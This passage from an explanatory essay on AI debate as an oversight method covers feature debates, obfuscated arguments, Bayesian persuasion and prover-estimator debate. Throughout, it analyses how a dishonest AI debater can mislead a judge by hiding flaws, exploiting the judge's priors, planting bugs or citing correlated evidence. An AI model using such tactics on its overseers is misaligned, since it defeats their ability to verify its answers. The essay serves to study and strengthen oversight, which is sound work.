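| 3 | 93.4% |
| 4 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 95.2% |
| 6 | 3.9% |
| 7 | 97.1% |
| 8 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0% |

The judge is most confident in the wrong answer just before learning the last fact. If each debater has four turns, whoever speaks last wins. If the judge already agrees with the last speaker, that debater reveals something irrelevant; otherwise, the debater reveals one more open valve. Either way, the judge ends up more than 90 percent sure of the last speaker's answer.

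When the dishonest debater speaks last, that debater steers the judge, because the verdict goes to whichever answer they defend. When the honest debater speaks last, the true answer wins just as easily. If the speaking order were random, the judge would keep half of their right beliefs and change half of their wrong ones. A judge who tossed a coin would produce the same numbers in the hundred-question test. An experimenter could tell the two judges apart by rerunning each debate with the order reversed.

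Kovařík and Carey recommend this check as a general warning sign. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. In the valve example the gap is more than 82 percentage points, so the error is at least 41 points whatever the truth is. But a debate can pass the check and still fail. On the all-open question, the judge's final belief is 1 in 32 under either order, and the false answer wins both times.

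A judge with an accurate prior would almost never be in this position. If each valve really has a 1 percent chance of being open, all ten will be open in about one plant in 10^20. The flipping becomes common only if the prior is wrong, for instance if the judge believes valves are usually closed when they are usually open.

### Problems that take longer to answer than to raise

A dishonest debater can also exploit unlikely problems that have equally unlikely solutions. Suppose the question is whether the plant is safe to start. The dishonest debater reveals that the plant's safety certificate has expired, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the regulator extended it. Before the debate, the judge had no reason to think about either fact. Kovařík and Carey show how to add any number of these pairs to a question with almost no effect on the judge's prior.

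Whether this leaves the judge uninformed or misled depends on how many facts it takes to solve each problem. Suppose each debater has eight turns and the honest one speaks last. If each problem takes one fact to solve, the dishonest debater raises eight problems and the honest debater solves them all. The honest debater then has no turns left to argue that the plant is safe, so the judge's belief ends where it started. If each problem takes three facts, solving three problems takes nine facts, and the honest debater has only eight turns. At least one problem remains unsolved, and the judge's belief that the plant is safe falls to almost zero, even if it started at 90 percent. If the dishonest debater speaks last, it can mislead the judge by raising a single problem in its final turn.

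These problems can therefore overturn a correct belief, but in this example they always count against the plant's safety, so a dishonest debater who has to argue that an unsafe plant is safe can't use them. This isn't steering, which would require a way to mislead the judge towards either answer. Like the flipping verdicts, the example also relies on a world that the judge considers extremely unlikely.

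### The answer the judge already favours

On the all-open question, "no" started with odds of 1,023 to 1 in its favour. The debater defending "no" only had to keep the debate from shifting those odds too far, and could do so with irrelevant facts, while the debater defending "yes" had to supply all the evidence. Whenever a debate adds little information, the side that the prior favours can win without offering evidence.

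A dishonest debater who can choose its answer will exploit this. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a prior of 20 percent and three false answers priors of 50, 25 and 5 percent. Suppose also that the debate favours the correct answer by a factor of *L* over whichever false answer it faces. A false answer wins if its prior is more than *L* times that of the correct answer. If the debate gives the judge no information (*L* = 1), the 50 percent and 25 percent answers both beat the correct one. At *L* = 2 only the 50 percent answer does, and at *L* = 3 none does.

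The 5 percent answer loses in every case. This differs from steering because the debater can only choose among mistakes the judge was already inclined to make.

### Questions that need only a few facts

Kovařík and Carey also identify questions on which feature debates work. The simplest depend on at most *N* features. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone, so neither can hide any of them.

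They also prove a result for features whose importance falls off quickly. Here, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, so the judge first learns whether its value is above or below a half, then which quarter it lies in, and so on. If changing the first feature can move the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on, the error is at most 1/2^√*N* (with the square root rounded down). With 25 turns per debater, the error is at most 1/32. The debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything. The all-open and parity questions don't meet this condition, because a single valve can change the answer from 0 to 1 however many others the judge has seen.

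Debate can also work well when facts are independent pieces of evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by its own fixed factor, whatever came before. Both debaters do best by showing their strongest evidence, and the speaking order doesn't matter.

If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, the judge can also work out how much the remaining facts could change the odds. Suppose 20 facts are relevant, each debater has revealed five, and the last fact from each moved the log-odds by 0.2. The ten unseen facts can move the log-odds by at most 2 in total. If the judge is at 95 percent, which is a log-odds of about 2.94, seeing all 20 facts would leave the judge at about 72 percent or higher.

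That guarantee is weak when one side has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones. Suppose a factory receives a batch of 300 parts. On average, 1 percent of parts are cracked in a good batch and 5 percent in a bad one. This batch is good and contains three cracked parts, the average number for a good batch. Each debater may show the judge three parts. The dishonest debater shows the three cracked ones, each of which is five times as likely in a bad batch. The honest debater shows three sound parts, each only 1.04 times as likely in a good batch. A judge who was 80 percent sure that the batch was good is now only 3.5 percent sure. The honest debater would need to show about 117 sound parts to cancel out the three cracked ones. If the judge had inspected all 300 parts, they would have been more than 99.9 percent sure that the batch was good.

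Here the judge has an accurate prior, the batch is ordinary, and both debaters have told the truth, but the dishonest debater has talked the judge out of a correct belief. As with the expired certificate, the method works in only one direction, because a dishonest debater arguing that a bad batch was good would have no comparable evidence to show.

### Asking why a debater chose these facts

The judge errs by treating the cracked parts as a random sample. A judge who realised that the debater had searched the batch for cracks would ask how often a search could find three cracked parts among 300. It could do so 58 percent of the time in a good batch and almost always in a bad one. The judge's confidence that the batch is good would then fall only from 80 to 70 percent, and the judge would still reach the right verdict.

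The same kind of reasoning answers the all-open question. The dishonest debater can see every valve and would win by revealing a closed one, so if it talks about the walls instead, no valve is closed. This matches an older result in economics. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker who understands the parties' motives and knows which facts are relevant may not need competing advisers. For an unsophisticated decision-maker, competition alone is generally not enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests, but in a feature debate the limit of *N* facts can still prevent the honest one from making its case.

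People often fail to draw this inference. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player chose whether to disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Kovařík and Carey's naive judge is therefore a reasonable model of at least some human judges.

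A judge can also account for selection by setting the rules in advance. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to increase or decrease productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each submits four historical examples, which the politician checks. One side has 32 genuine examples and the other has eight, so both can easily find four. The politician therefore learns nothing just from seeing four valid examples on each side.

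The politician can instead publish a random ranking of all sets of four examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets, and the one with eight can make only 70, so the side with less evidence has the top-ranked set about 0.2 percent of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that this kind of rule works well whenever the side that ought to win has many more arguments. Deciding whether a given debate has a rule that never errs is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

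Neither approach helps with the parity question. Both debaters can reveal the same valves, and no set of fewer than ten favours either answer, so the judge can infer nothing from their choices.

### Claims that nobody can check

The main limitation of feature debates is that debaters can reveal facts but can't make broader claims. In a real debate about a photograph, one debater would say that a brown patch is a dog's ear, the other would say that it's a white cat's collar, and they would argue about smaller details until the judge could settle the dispute by checking one pixel. Kovařík and Carey expected claims like these to make debates much more efficient. They also left out manipulation, collusion and badly played debates, and they did not establish which real questions resemble their examples.

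Broader claims make the valve questions easy. On the all-open question, the honest debater claims that all ten valves are open. The other debater has to name one that is closed, and the judge checks it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. One debater writes out every step of the calculation behind its answer, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. The judge reads only the choice of step and the three values involved. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge has to read about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a plant with 1,024 valves, that is 13 bits for the all-open question and a few more for parity, whereas a feature debate could take 1,024 turns each.

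Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The valve questions don't require that assumption, since any debater who can see the valves can do the calculation. The judge was therefore uninformed in the feature debates because of the rules, which let debaters show facts but not commit to claims about facts they hadn't shown.

Obfuscated arguments fail for a different reason. Kovařík and Carey excluded lies because they assumed an opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check it, so lying would never help a debater. That holds only if the opponent can find the lie. Their paper mentions debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension but does not analyse it.

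Suppose the valves are now behind panels. Both debaters know from the plant's flow meter that exactly one valve is closed, but neither knows which. If the dishonest debater claims that all ten are open and the judge can remove only one panel, the honest debater has to guess which panel to pick, like the engineer who couldn't find the bug. If the judge accepts any unrefuted claim, the lie succeeds nine times out of ten.

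The type of question affects which false answers a debater can hide in this way. To defend "all ten valves are open", a dishonest debater needs only one false statement among ten. To defend "not all are open" in the format that Li and colleagues use, it has to say which valves are closed, and the honest debater can ask the judge to check one of them. A debater can therefore hide a false "yes" to the all-open question but not a false "no". On a parity question, changing any one of the ten stated positions changes the answer, so one false statement is enough to support either answer. A dishonest debater could then defend either one, provided that neither side could tell which statement was false, as in the logic construction with hidden flaws.

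Reasoning about motives can now mislead the judge. Suppose the judge starts with a 50 percent chance that all ten valves are open and a 50 percent chance that exactly one is closed. The honest debater picks a panel, and the valve behind it turns out to be open. A judge who knows that the honest debater was guessing should raise the chance that all ten are open only to 52.6 percent. A judge who is 90 percent sure that the honest debater can see every valve will think the debater would almost certainly have picked the closed valve if there were one, and will raise that chance to 91.7 percent.

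## When one side can blur what the other has shown

In a feature debate, a fact stays in front of the judge once a debater has revealed it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, study what happens when the second speaker can damage the first speaker's evidence. When the speakers have opposed interests, letting the second speaker damage evidence leaves the audience at its prior, while letting them add evidence brings out the truth. The model comes from economics and isn't about AI, but this result gives a formal reason to expect erasure. However, the model's audience always knows how the speakers produced their evidence, which the judge of an AI debate usually doesn't know.

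### Two speakers and an audience

An accuser and a respondent argue about an accusation in front of an audience. The truth about the accusation, called the state, is a number *θ* between 0 and 1. Nobody knows *θ* at the start, and everyone has the same prior over it. Audience members differ in how strong a case they require. A person with threshold *t* supports the accuser if the expected value of *θ*, given what they have learned, is above *t*. Each side wants as much support as it can get.

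The accuser moves first and chooses a rule for producing messages, which gives the probability of each message in each possible state. For example, the accuser might hire an expert witness of known reliability. The respondent sees this rule and chooses a second one, whose message may depend on the state and on the accuser's message. Chance then determines the state, and the two rules produce their messages. Neither side can change its rule at that point. The audience knows both rules, sees the respondent's message, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

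In the constructive version, the respondent's message must include everything in the accuser's, so the respondent can add information but can't hide any. In the obfuscating version, which Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call toxic, the respondent can only garble the accuser's message by adding random noise. If the accuser's expert reports "guilty", the respondent might arrange for the audience to hear "innocent" half the time. The audience would know about the arrangement and trust the report less. Outright lying is impossible here because it would work only if the audience didn't know how often to expect a lie.

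### What the theorems prove

Let *q* be the share of the audience that supports the accuser, and let *u*_A and *u*_R be the accuser's and respondent's utilities. The theorems depend on the ratio *u*′_A(*q*)/*u*′_R(1 − *q*), which compares what the accuser gains from a little more support with what the respondent loses. The ratio is constant when the debate is zero-sum or both sides are risk-neutral.

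| Theorem | Ratio | Equilibrium outcome | When no other outcome is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Full disclosure in the constructive version, no disclosure in the obfuscating version | If both shape assumptions hold |
| 2 | Decreasing | No disclosure in the obfuscating version | If the ratio is strictly decreasing, or both shape assumptions hold |
| 3 | Increasing, and both shape assumptions hold | Full disclosure in the constructive version | Always |

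One shape assumption is that the density of the audience's thresholds is strictly log-concave, which gives it a single peak. The other is that each side's marginal utility is log-concave, so a side becomes less willing to risk its support as that support grows. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk associate the decreasing ratio with democracies and the increasing one with autocracies, but AI debate is zero-sum, so only Theorem 1 matters here.

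The paper's abstract describes zero-sum obfuscating debates as "completely uninformative". Theorem 1 fully supports this only under the shape assumptions. Without them, no disclosure is one equilibrium, and there may be others. For example, suppose each debater's reward is the probability that a single judge assigns to its side. If the prior probability that the accuser is right is 30 percent, the accuser's average reward is 0.30 whether the judge learns everything or nothing. Neither side has a reason to add noise or to avoid it, so any amount of information is consistent with equilibrium.

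This gap matters less when the judge has to return a verdict. Each side's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum debate, so if the respondent always wins when the judge learns nothing, they always win in the other equilibria too. The judge's probability estimate might move from 30 percent to 10 or 40, but never far enough to change the verdict.

### Either side can force the outcome

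The proof is easiest to follow when the accusation is simply true or false. Suppose a single judge gives it a 30 percent chance of being true and will uphold it at 50 percent or more. In the obfuscating version, the respondent wins if the judge learns nothing, so the respondent blurs the accuser's evidence completely. If the prior were 70 percent, the accuser would want the judge to learn nothing and could ensure this by offering no evidence, because the respondent can blur evidence but can't supply any. Whichever side the prior favours can therefore prevent the judge from learning anything, and it doesn't matter who speaks first.

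In the constructive version, the side the prior disfavors can make sure the judge learns the truth. When the prior is 30 percent, the accuser has reason to do this, because it never wins if the judge learns nothing but wins 30 percent of the time if the judge learns everything. When the prior is 70 percent, the respondent has the same incentive and reveals everything.

The general argument is much the same. In a zero-sum debate, any outcome that one side prefers to full disclosure is worse for the other side, which can respond by revealing the state, so neither side can do better than it would under full disclosure. The proof for the obfuscating version replaces "full disclosure" with "no disclosure" and "revealing" with "garbling".

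These results hold for every prior, which Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk describe as perhaps surprising. The prior doesn't affect how much the audience learns, but in an obfuscating debate it determines which side wins. Erasure at a prior of 70 percent means that the judge upholds every accusation, including the false ones.

### Sixty convictions when thirty are guilty

Noise can stop a judge from learning, but a speaker might also hope to push the judge towards a particular answer. Bayes' rule limits how far this can go. If the judge updates correctly, the average of the possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. So if some messages would raise the judge's belief in an answer, others must lower it.

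*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows, with the example of a prosecutor, that decisions can still move a long way. A judge starts out believing that the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches at least 50 percent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses what investigation to run, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

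Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A "guilty" result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, and the other 40 defendants are certainly innocent. The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, as it must be, but she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

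The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, since 61 at a 50 percent chance of guilt each would push the average above 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game, including those where it may withhold evidence or send messages nobody can verify. A stricter judge who required 90 percent confidence would convict at most about 33 people, only about three of them innocent.

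He gains because the verdict flips when the judge's probability of guilt crosses a threshold. If his reward were the judge's stated probability of guilt, it would average 0.30 under any investigation, like the accuser's reward in the earlier example. Training debaters on the judge's probabilities instead of on wins would remove this particular incentive, provided that the judge updates correctly.

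The judge hasn't become less accurate, either. Without the investigation, she acquits everyone, so she is right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With it, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 times. A debate has the same effect when it overturns as many right beliefs as it corrects wrong ones.

A judge with an accurate prior who updates correctly can't score below her blind baseline on average, because she could always ignore the evidence and keep that score. The prosecutor can talk her out of right beliefs, but no more often than he talks her out of wrong ones. Full steering can't happen to this judge, because it would overturn her right beliefs and correct none of her wrong ones.

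### Adding a defence

Now suppose the defence can order a further test after seeing the prosecutor's result. A "guilty" result leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 50 percent, so even a weak test can change her verdict. The defence could order one that confirms guilt in 2 percent of guilty defendants and shows nothing otherwise. When the test shows nothing, her belief falls to 49.5 percent and she acquits. Convictions drop from 60 percent of defendants to 0.6 percent.

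The prosecutor can protect himself by running a more accurate investigation. Every investigation in the table identifies all the guilty defendants, and they differ only in how many innocent ones they accuse. The defence's best reply is always a test that proves guilt in some cases and leaves the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt just below 50 percent in the rest.

| Judge's belief after a "guilty" result | Convictions with no defence | Convictions after the defence's best reply |
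|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The prosecutor does best by being as vague as the judge will tolerate if he has no opponent, but by revealing the truth if he has one. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove more generally that full revelation is always an equilibrium when there are two or more senders. It is the only equilibrium if the game is zero-sum and the senders' payoffs are sufficiently non-linear in the judge's belief. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar result for senders who can run independent experiments.

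People only partly follow this logic. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), students guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red and seven blue. A sender, who earned money only if the guess was red, could choose a detector that always showed the true colour, choose one that showed red for every red ball and for 20 percent of blue ones, or send no signal. In some sessions, a second sender, who earned money only if the guess was blue, could then reply with another detector.

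Receivers guessed correctly 86 percent of the time with one sender and 93 percent with two. In theory, a first sender who faces an opponent should always choose the accurate detector, but first senders most often chose the biased one. It paid about as well in practice because second senders and receivers didn't always respond optimally. The second sender's signals provided 73 percent of the extra information, so most of the gain didn't come from the first sender being more candid. Nobody could garble anyone else's signal, so the experiment tests only the constructive version.

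### An obfuscated argument removes nothing

Gentzkow and Kamenica explicitly assume, among other things, that the receiver can process any amount of information without effort, so no sender can "drown out" the others with useless messages. A long AI debate in front of a human judge breaks this assumption. A judge who gives up halfway through the transcript has in effect received a garbled version of the honest debater's case, and the obfuscating model describes that situation quite well.

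Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, by contrast, add a false proof to the debate but leave the honest debater's statements untouched, so a judge with unlimited patience would still have everything the honest debater said. Under the model's classification, this is a constructive debate, so the judge should learn the truth.

The judge doesn't learn the state because the proof of Theorem 1 requires each side to be able to reveal it alone. An honest debater who knows that there is a flaw but can't find it can't do that. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as whatever the most informative available investigation would show. On that definition, full disclosure means only that the judge learns everything the debaters can demonstrate. If they can demonstrate only that ten of 1,024 leaves are true, the judge can have full disclosure and still believe almost exactly what they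 believed before the debate. A judge who updates correctly is therefore left uninformed in both kinds of debate.

Other differences are harder to assess. Speakers in the model choose their rules before learning the state, while an AI debater may already know which answer is correct. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that their extreme results would also hold if speakers knew the state first, since the side that wanted disclosure or silence could still force it. The judge also needs a list of the possible states, which one participant in an online discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion* expected to be practically impossible to draw up in most cases.

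*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) comes closer to modelling a false proof. In its example, a central bank publishes an official report, but with some probability the country's leader replaces it with a message of their own. A firm deciding how much to invest can't tell whether it is reading the bank's report or the leader's message.

Suppose the prosecutor had the same power and sometimes replaced a result with "guilty". If he did this for more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, a judge who knew the rate would stop convicting, because a "guilty" result would leave her less than 50 percent confident of guilt.

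### A judge who thinks flaws are easy to find

Nobody tells the judge of an AI debate how often an argument for a false claim goes unrefuted. Suppose that 30 out of 100 claims are true. One debater argues for each claim and the other looks for a flaw. The other debater never finds a flaw in arguments for true claims, and finds none in 99 percent of arguments for false ones. A judge who knows this rate and sees that no flaw was found will put the probability that the claim is true at 30.2 percent, and reject the claim.

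Now suppose the judge believes that only 20 percent of false arguments survive. The same unrefuted argument then raises the judge's belief in a claim to 68 percent, so the judge accepts about 99 of the 100 claims, and 69 of those are false. The judge is right 31 times, while a judge who heard nothing and rejected every claim would be right 70 times. The average final belief is also about 68 percent, more than twice the prior. The rule about averages, the limit of 60 convictions and the guarantee of doing at least as well as the blind baseline all fail, because each depends on the judge knowing how the evidence came about. The threshold is again 3/7, so a judge who believes the survival rate is below about 43 percent will accept nearly every claim.

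The judge would make the same mistake about an argument for the opposite answer. If the dishonest debater defended that answer, which has a prior of 70 percent, the judge would end up 92 percent sure of it. So a dishonest debater who makes the case steers the judge toward its answer when the honest one can only look for flaws.

The prediction of erasure still holds when both debaters present arguments that nobody can fault and the judge makes the same mistake about each. The two arguments cancel out, as ten clean checks on each side do, and the judge stays at the prior however badly they have misjudged the survival rate.

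When no flaw is found in either debater's argument, the effects on the judge's belief don't cancel out if one argument looks easier to check than the other. Suppose the judge believes that a flaw in the honest debater's argument would escape notice 40 percent of the time, but a flaw in the dishonest debater's only 10 percent of the time. If no flaw is found in either, the judge multiplies the odds on the false answer by four, which raises its probability from 30 percent to 63 percent. A dishonest debater facing this judge would want to hide a flaw in an argument that looks easy to check.

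## Prover-estimator debate: when lying earns nothing and some truths earn nothing

A judge who overestimates how easily debaters find flaws will believe too many unrefuted arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol in which the judge doesn't have to make that estimate. The second debater says how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, and no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a lying debater then earns almost nothing on average, even when nobody can locate the flaw. However, an honest debater can also earn almost nothing if the argument for its true answer is fragile.

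### The rules

The prover, Alice, answers a yes/no question. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, so that if he said 70 percent, it comes out yes 70 percent of the time. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round after that has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
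2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and uses an agreed rule for combining them, for example that all of them must be true, or most of them.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and a random draw makes each one true or false. His later probabilities may depend on the earlier draws.
4. The rule combines the draws into a yes or no for the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
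5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and that decision replaces Bob's draws. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of 1/*r* each round, where *r* is a fixed reward ratio below 1. With *r* = 1/4 and two rounds of splitting, the opening draw is worth 1/64, the two splits are worth 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's decision is worth 1.

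Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60 percent chance and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 90 percent, he has contradicted himself by 30 points in the direction she named, and at stakes of 1/16 she gains about 0.019 on average. If his probabilities imply 40 percent, she loses 0.0125.

The judge's decision in a debate only sets the rewards and doesn't settle the original question. Training on those rewards is supposed to teach Alice to answer correctly. Steering would therefore mean that Alice can earn rewards for whichever answer she chooses, and erasure would mean that she earns nothing whether her answer is true or false.

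### Why a liar breaks even

Suppose Alice claims that a 100-line function works. Both debaters know that exactly one line is faulty, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the faulty line and would have failed 99 times out of 100. Under prover-estimator debate, he can instead give the function no chance of working and each line a 99 percent chance of being correct. Alice can't catch him in a contradiction, because he can adjust each line's estimate to the outcomes drawn for earlier lines so that exactly one line always comes out faulty.

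She can still pick a line and say that 99 percent is too low. The judge finds nothing wrong with the line 99 times out of 100, and she gains 0.01 each time. The other time she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If she says "too high" instead, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare a liar's guesses about Bob's errors to coin flips in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the protocol. The comparison describes her earnings better than her accuracy, since in this example she can name the right direction 99 percent of the time. Under the 2019 rules, which treated an unrefuted argument as correct, that accuracy would have won her the debates.

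In real arguments, some kinds of lines are less reliable than others. Alice may have noticed that lines handling dates are correct only 90 percent of the time. If Bob gives every line 99 percent, she can pick a date line, say "too high" and earn 0.09 on average. To stop her, Bob needs probabilities whose errors follow no pattern she could exploit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by using online gradient descent, a method that improves a set of numbers through small corrections, each based on the latest error. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. The next step is to look for a test that separates his estimates from the truth and takes little enough computation for Alice to run, such as "Does this line handle dates?" A small change to Bob's probabilities reduces the advantage this test gives her, and the search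 begins again. A standard result about online gradient descent limits how many corrections Bob needs before no such test gives Alice an advantage above some small amount *δ*.

The size of the computation behind Bob's answers grows roughly as 4^*q*/*δ*², where *q* is the number of sub-claims. With *δ* at 0.01, that is about ten million for five sub-claims and ten billion for ten, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore covers only splits into a small, fixed number of parts, and Alice would need several rounds to reach 100 lines.

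Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing which sub-claims are true. It proves that Bob has a good strategy that isn't too large, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so Bob may be badly wrong about a particular question as long as Alice can't tell which one.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose she planted the bug herself. Bob gives every line 99 percent, Alice picks the faulty one and says "too high", and the judge's decision gives her a score of 0.99. She is rewarded for exposing the bug in the function she said was working. She could do this with any false answer for which she can plant a flaw, so this would be steering. Irving replied that the debaters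 should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. He accepted that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob has no defence against.

### Hiding a lie in small doses

Now suppose Alice correctly answers yes. An honest Bob says 100 percent, and Alice earns 1/64 from the opening draw. Bob can keep that 1/64 by saying 0 percent, but then he has to avoid contradicting himself in later rounds.

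Whether he can depends on the structure of Alice's argument. Suppose it rests on a two-thirds majority of papers, as in Li and colleagues' example. It then fails only if at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support the claim. To make it fail in every draw, Bob's estimate for one of those papers has to be at least 25 points too low, and Alice picks that paper. If she supports her claim about it with another two-thirds majority, one of his estimates in the next split has to be at least 6.25 points too low.

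If the argument is instead a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, Bob needs only one step to fail in each draw. He can be 1 point too low on every step, or 0.01 points too low if each step is split into another 100. The table compares the two arguments when Bob spreads his error as thinly as he can.

| When Bob's lie ends | Stakes | Bob's error, two-thirds majority | Alice earns | Bob's error, 100 necessary steps | Alice earns |
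|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 1/16 | 100 points | 0.0625 | 100 points | 0.0625 |
| At the second split | 1/4 | 25 points | 0.0625 | 1 point | 0.0025 |
| When the judge decides | 1 | 6.25 points | 0.0625 | 0.01 points | 0.0001 |

Bob avoids losing 0.0156 by lying at the start. Against the majority argument, he loses four times that amount wherever the lie ends, so he does better by telling the truth. Against the chain, he can keep lying until the judge decides and lose only 0.0001. Alice then earns less than a hundredth of what she would against an honest Bob, even though she has told the truth throughout.

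Stability excludes arguments like the chain. In the paper's appendix, a step is *ρ*-stable if an error of size *e* in the sub-claims can change the probability of the main claim by at most *ρe*. The two-thirds majority has a *ρ* of 4 and the chain has a *ρ* of 100. The proofs use *r* = 1/*ρ*, so that the stakes rise as fast as Bob's error can shrink. If he starts with an error of *e* and there are *d* rounds of splitting, his best possible result from lying is (*r*^(*d*+1) − *r*^*d*)*e*, which is always negative.

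A developer could protect the chain by setting *r* to 1/100, but the opening draw would then be worth one millionth of the judge's decision, a reward very hard to detect in training. For stable arguments, the paper's main theorem gives an honest prover a reward of about 1/*n* when the full argument has *n*^*c* leaves. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 3, training would start to get a useful signal after about a thousand debates, whereas a challenger guessing where to look for a single flaw would find it about once in a billion tries.

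### Nine pieces of evidence

Suppose an argument has nine sub-claims, all true, and Bob's probability for each is 5 points too low. The table gives the chance that the main claim wrongly comes out false, which depends heavily on whether the errors coincide.

| Rule for the main claim | Bob's errors are independent | Bob arranges the errors to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sub-claims must be true | 37% | 45% |
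| At least five must be true | 0.003% | 9% |

When the errors are independent, five almost never occur together. But Bob's probabilities may depend on earlier draws, so he can make five sub-claims fail at once 9 percent of the time and none fail otherwise, while each sub-claim still fails only 5 percent of the time.

The paper's main text rules out this arrangement by limiting Bob's error on each sub-claim, whatever the earlier draws were. It also requires the error in the main claim to be smaller than the errors in the sub-claims. The majority vote meets that condition, but the nine-part conjunction fails it badly. The appendix allows Bob to arrange his errors but lets them grow by a factor of up to *ρ*, which is 1.8 for the vote and 9 for the conjunction.

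Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make a fragile argument stable. The prover replaces each question to the judge with many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It requires each piece to remain reliable even after the judge learns how the others turned out.

### Usefulness and safety

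Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Only the honest prover needs it. When Alice lies, Bob can find good enough probabilities even if her argument is unstable and no one can find the flaw.

In effect, the protocol leaves the judge uninformed where it would otherwise have been misled. The prover now earns nothing for defending the buggy 100-line function, but it also earns nothing for defending a correct function if its only defence is that all 100 lines are right. The default is now to give an unrefuted argument no credit, rather than to accept it.

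When true and false answers both earn nothing, training gives Alice no reason to prefer the truth. The opening draw can also favour the answer Bob already thinks is more likely. If neither debater can settle a question and Bob honestly gives yes a 70 percent probability, Alice earns 0.7/64 on average for answering yes and 0.3/64 for answering no. An erased judge likewise rewards answers that fit the prior.

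Developers can at least see that this is happening. Soundness limits Alice's average reward to roughly the opening stake times the share of her answers that are correct. If she averages 90 percent of the stake while Bob plays his best reply, at least about 90 percent of her answers must be correct. The missing 10 percent could come from lies or from true answers that lacked a stable argument. If Bob is poorly trained, a high average is little evidence that her answers are correct, because Alice can earn extra from his mistakes.

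The claim about safety has an exception, which the paper acknowledges. Developers who use voting to make arguments stable have to know that the evidence is independent. Suppose nine sources are each right 80 percent of the time. If they are independent, a majority of them is right 98 percent of the time. If eight of them copied the ninth, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. A dishonest prover could look for nine papers that all rely on the same faulty dataset. The argument would be stable and each paper would report what the prover says it does, but the conclusion would be false. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so a prover who can find such evidence for any answer can steer the outcome.

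### Fragile arguments that lose at once

An October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues builds on this one and makes the treatment of fragile arguments explicit. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. Bob calculates how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses immediately if the result is above an agreed limit *ρ*. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds he works out from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need any idea of which answers are wrong. After *d* rounds, the judge checks one leaf.

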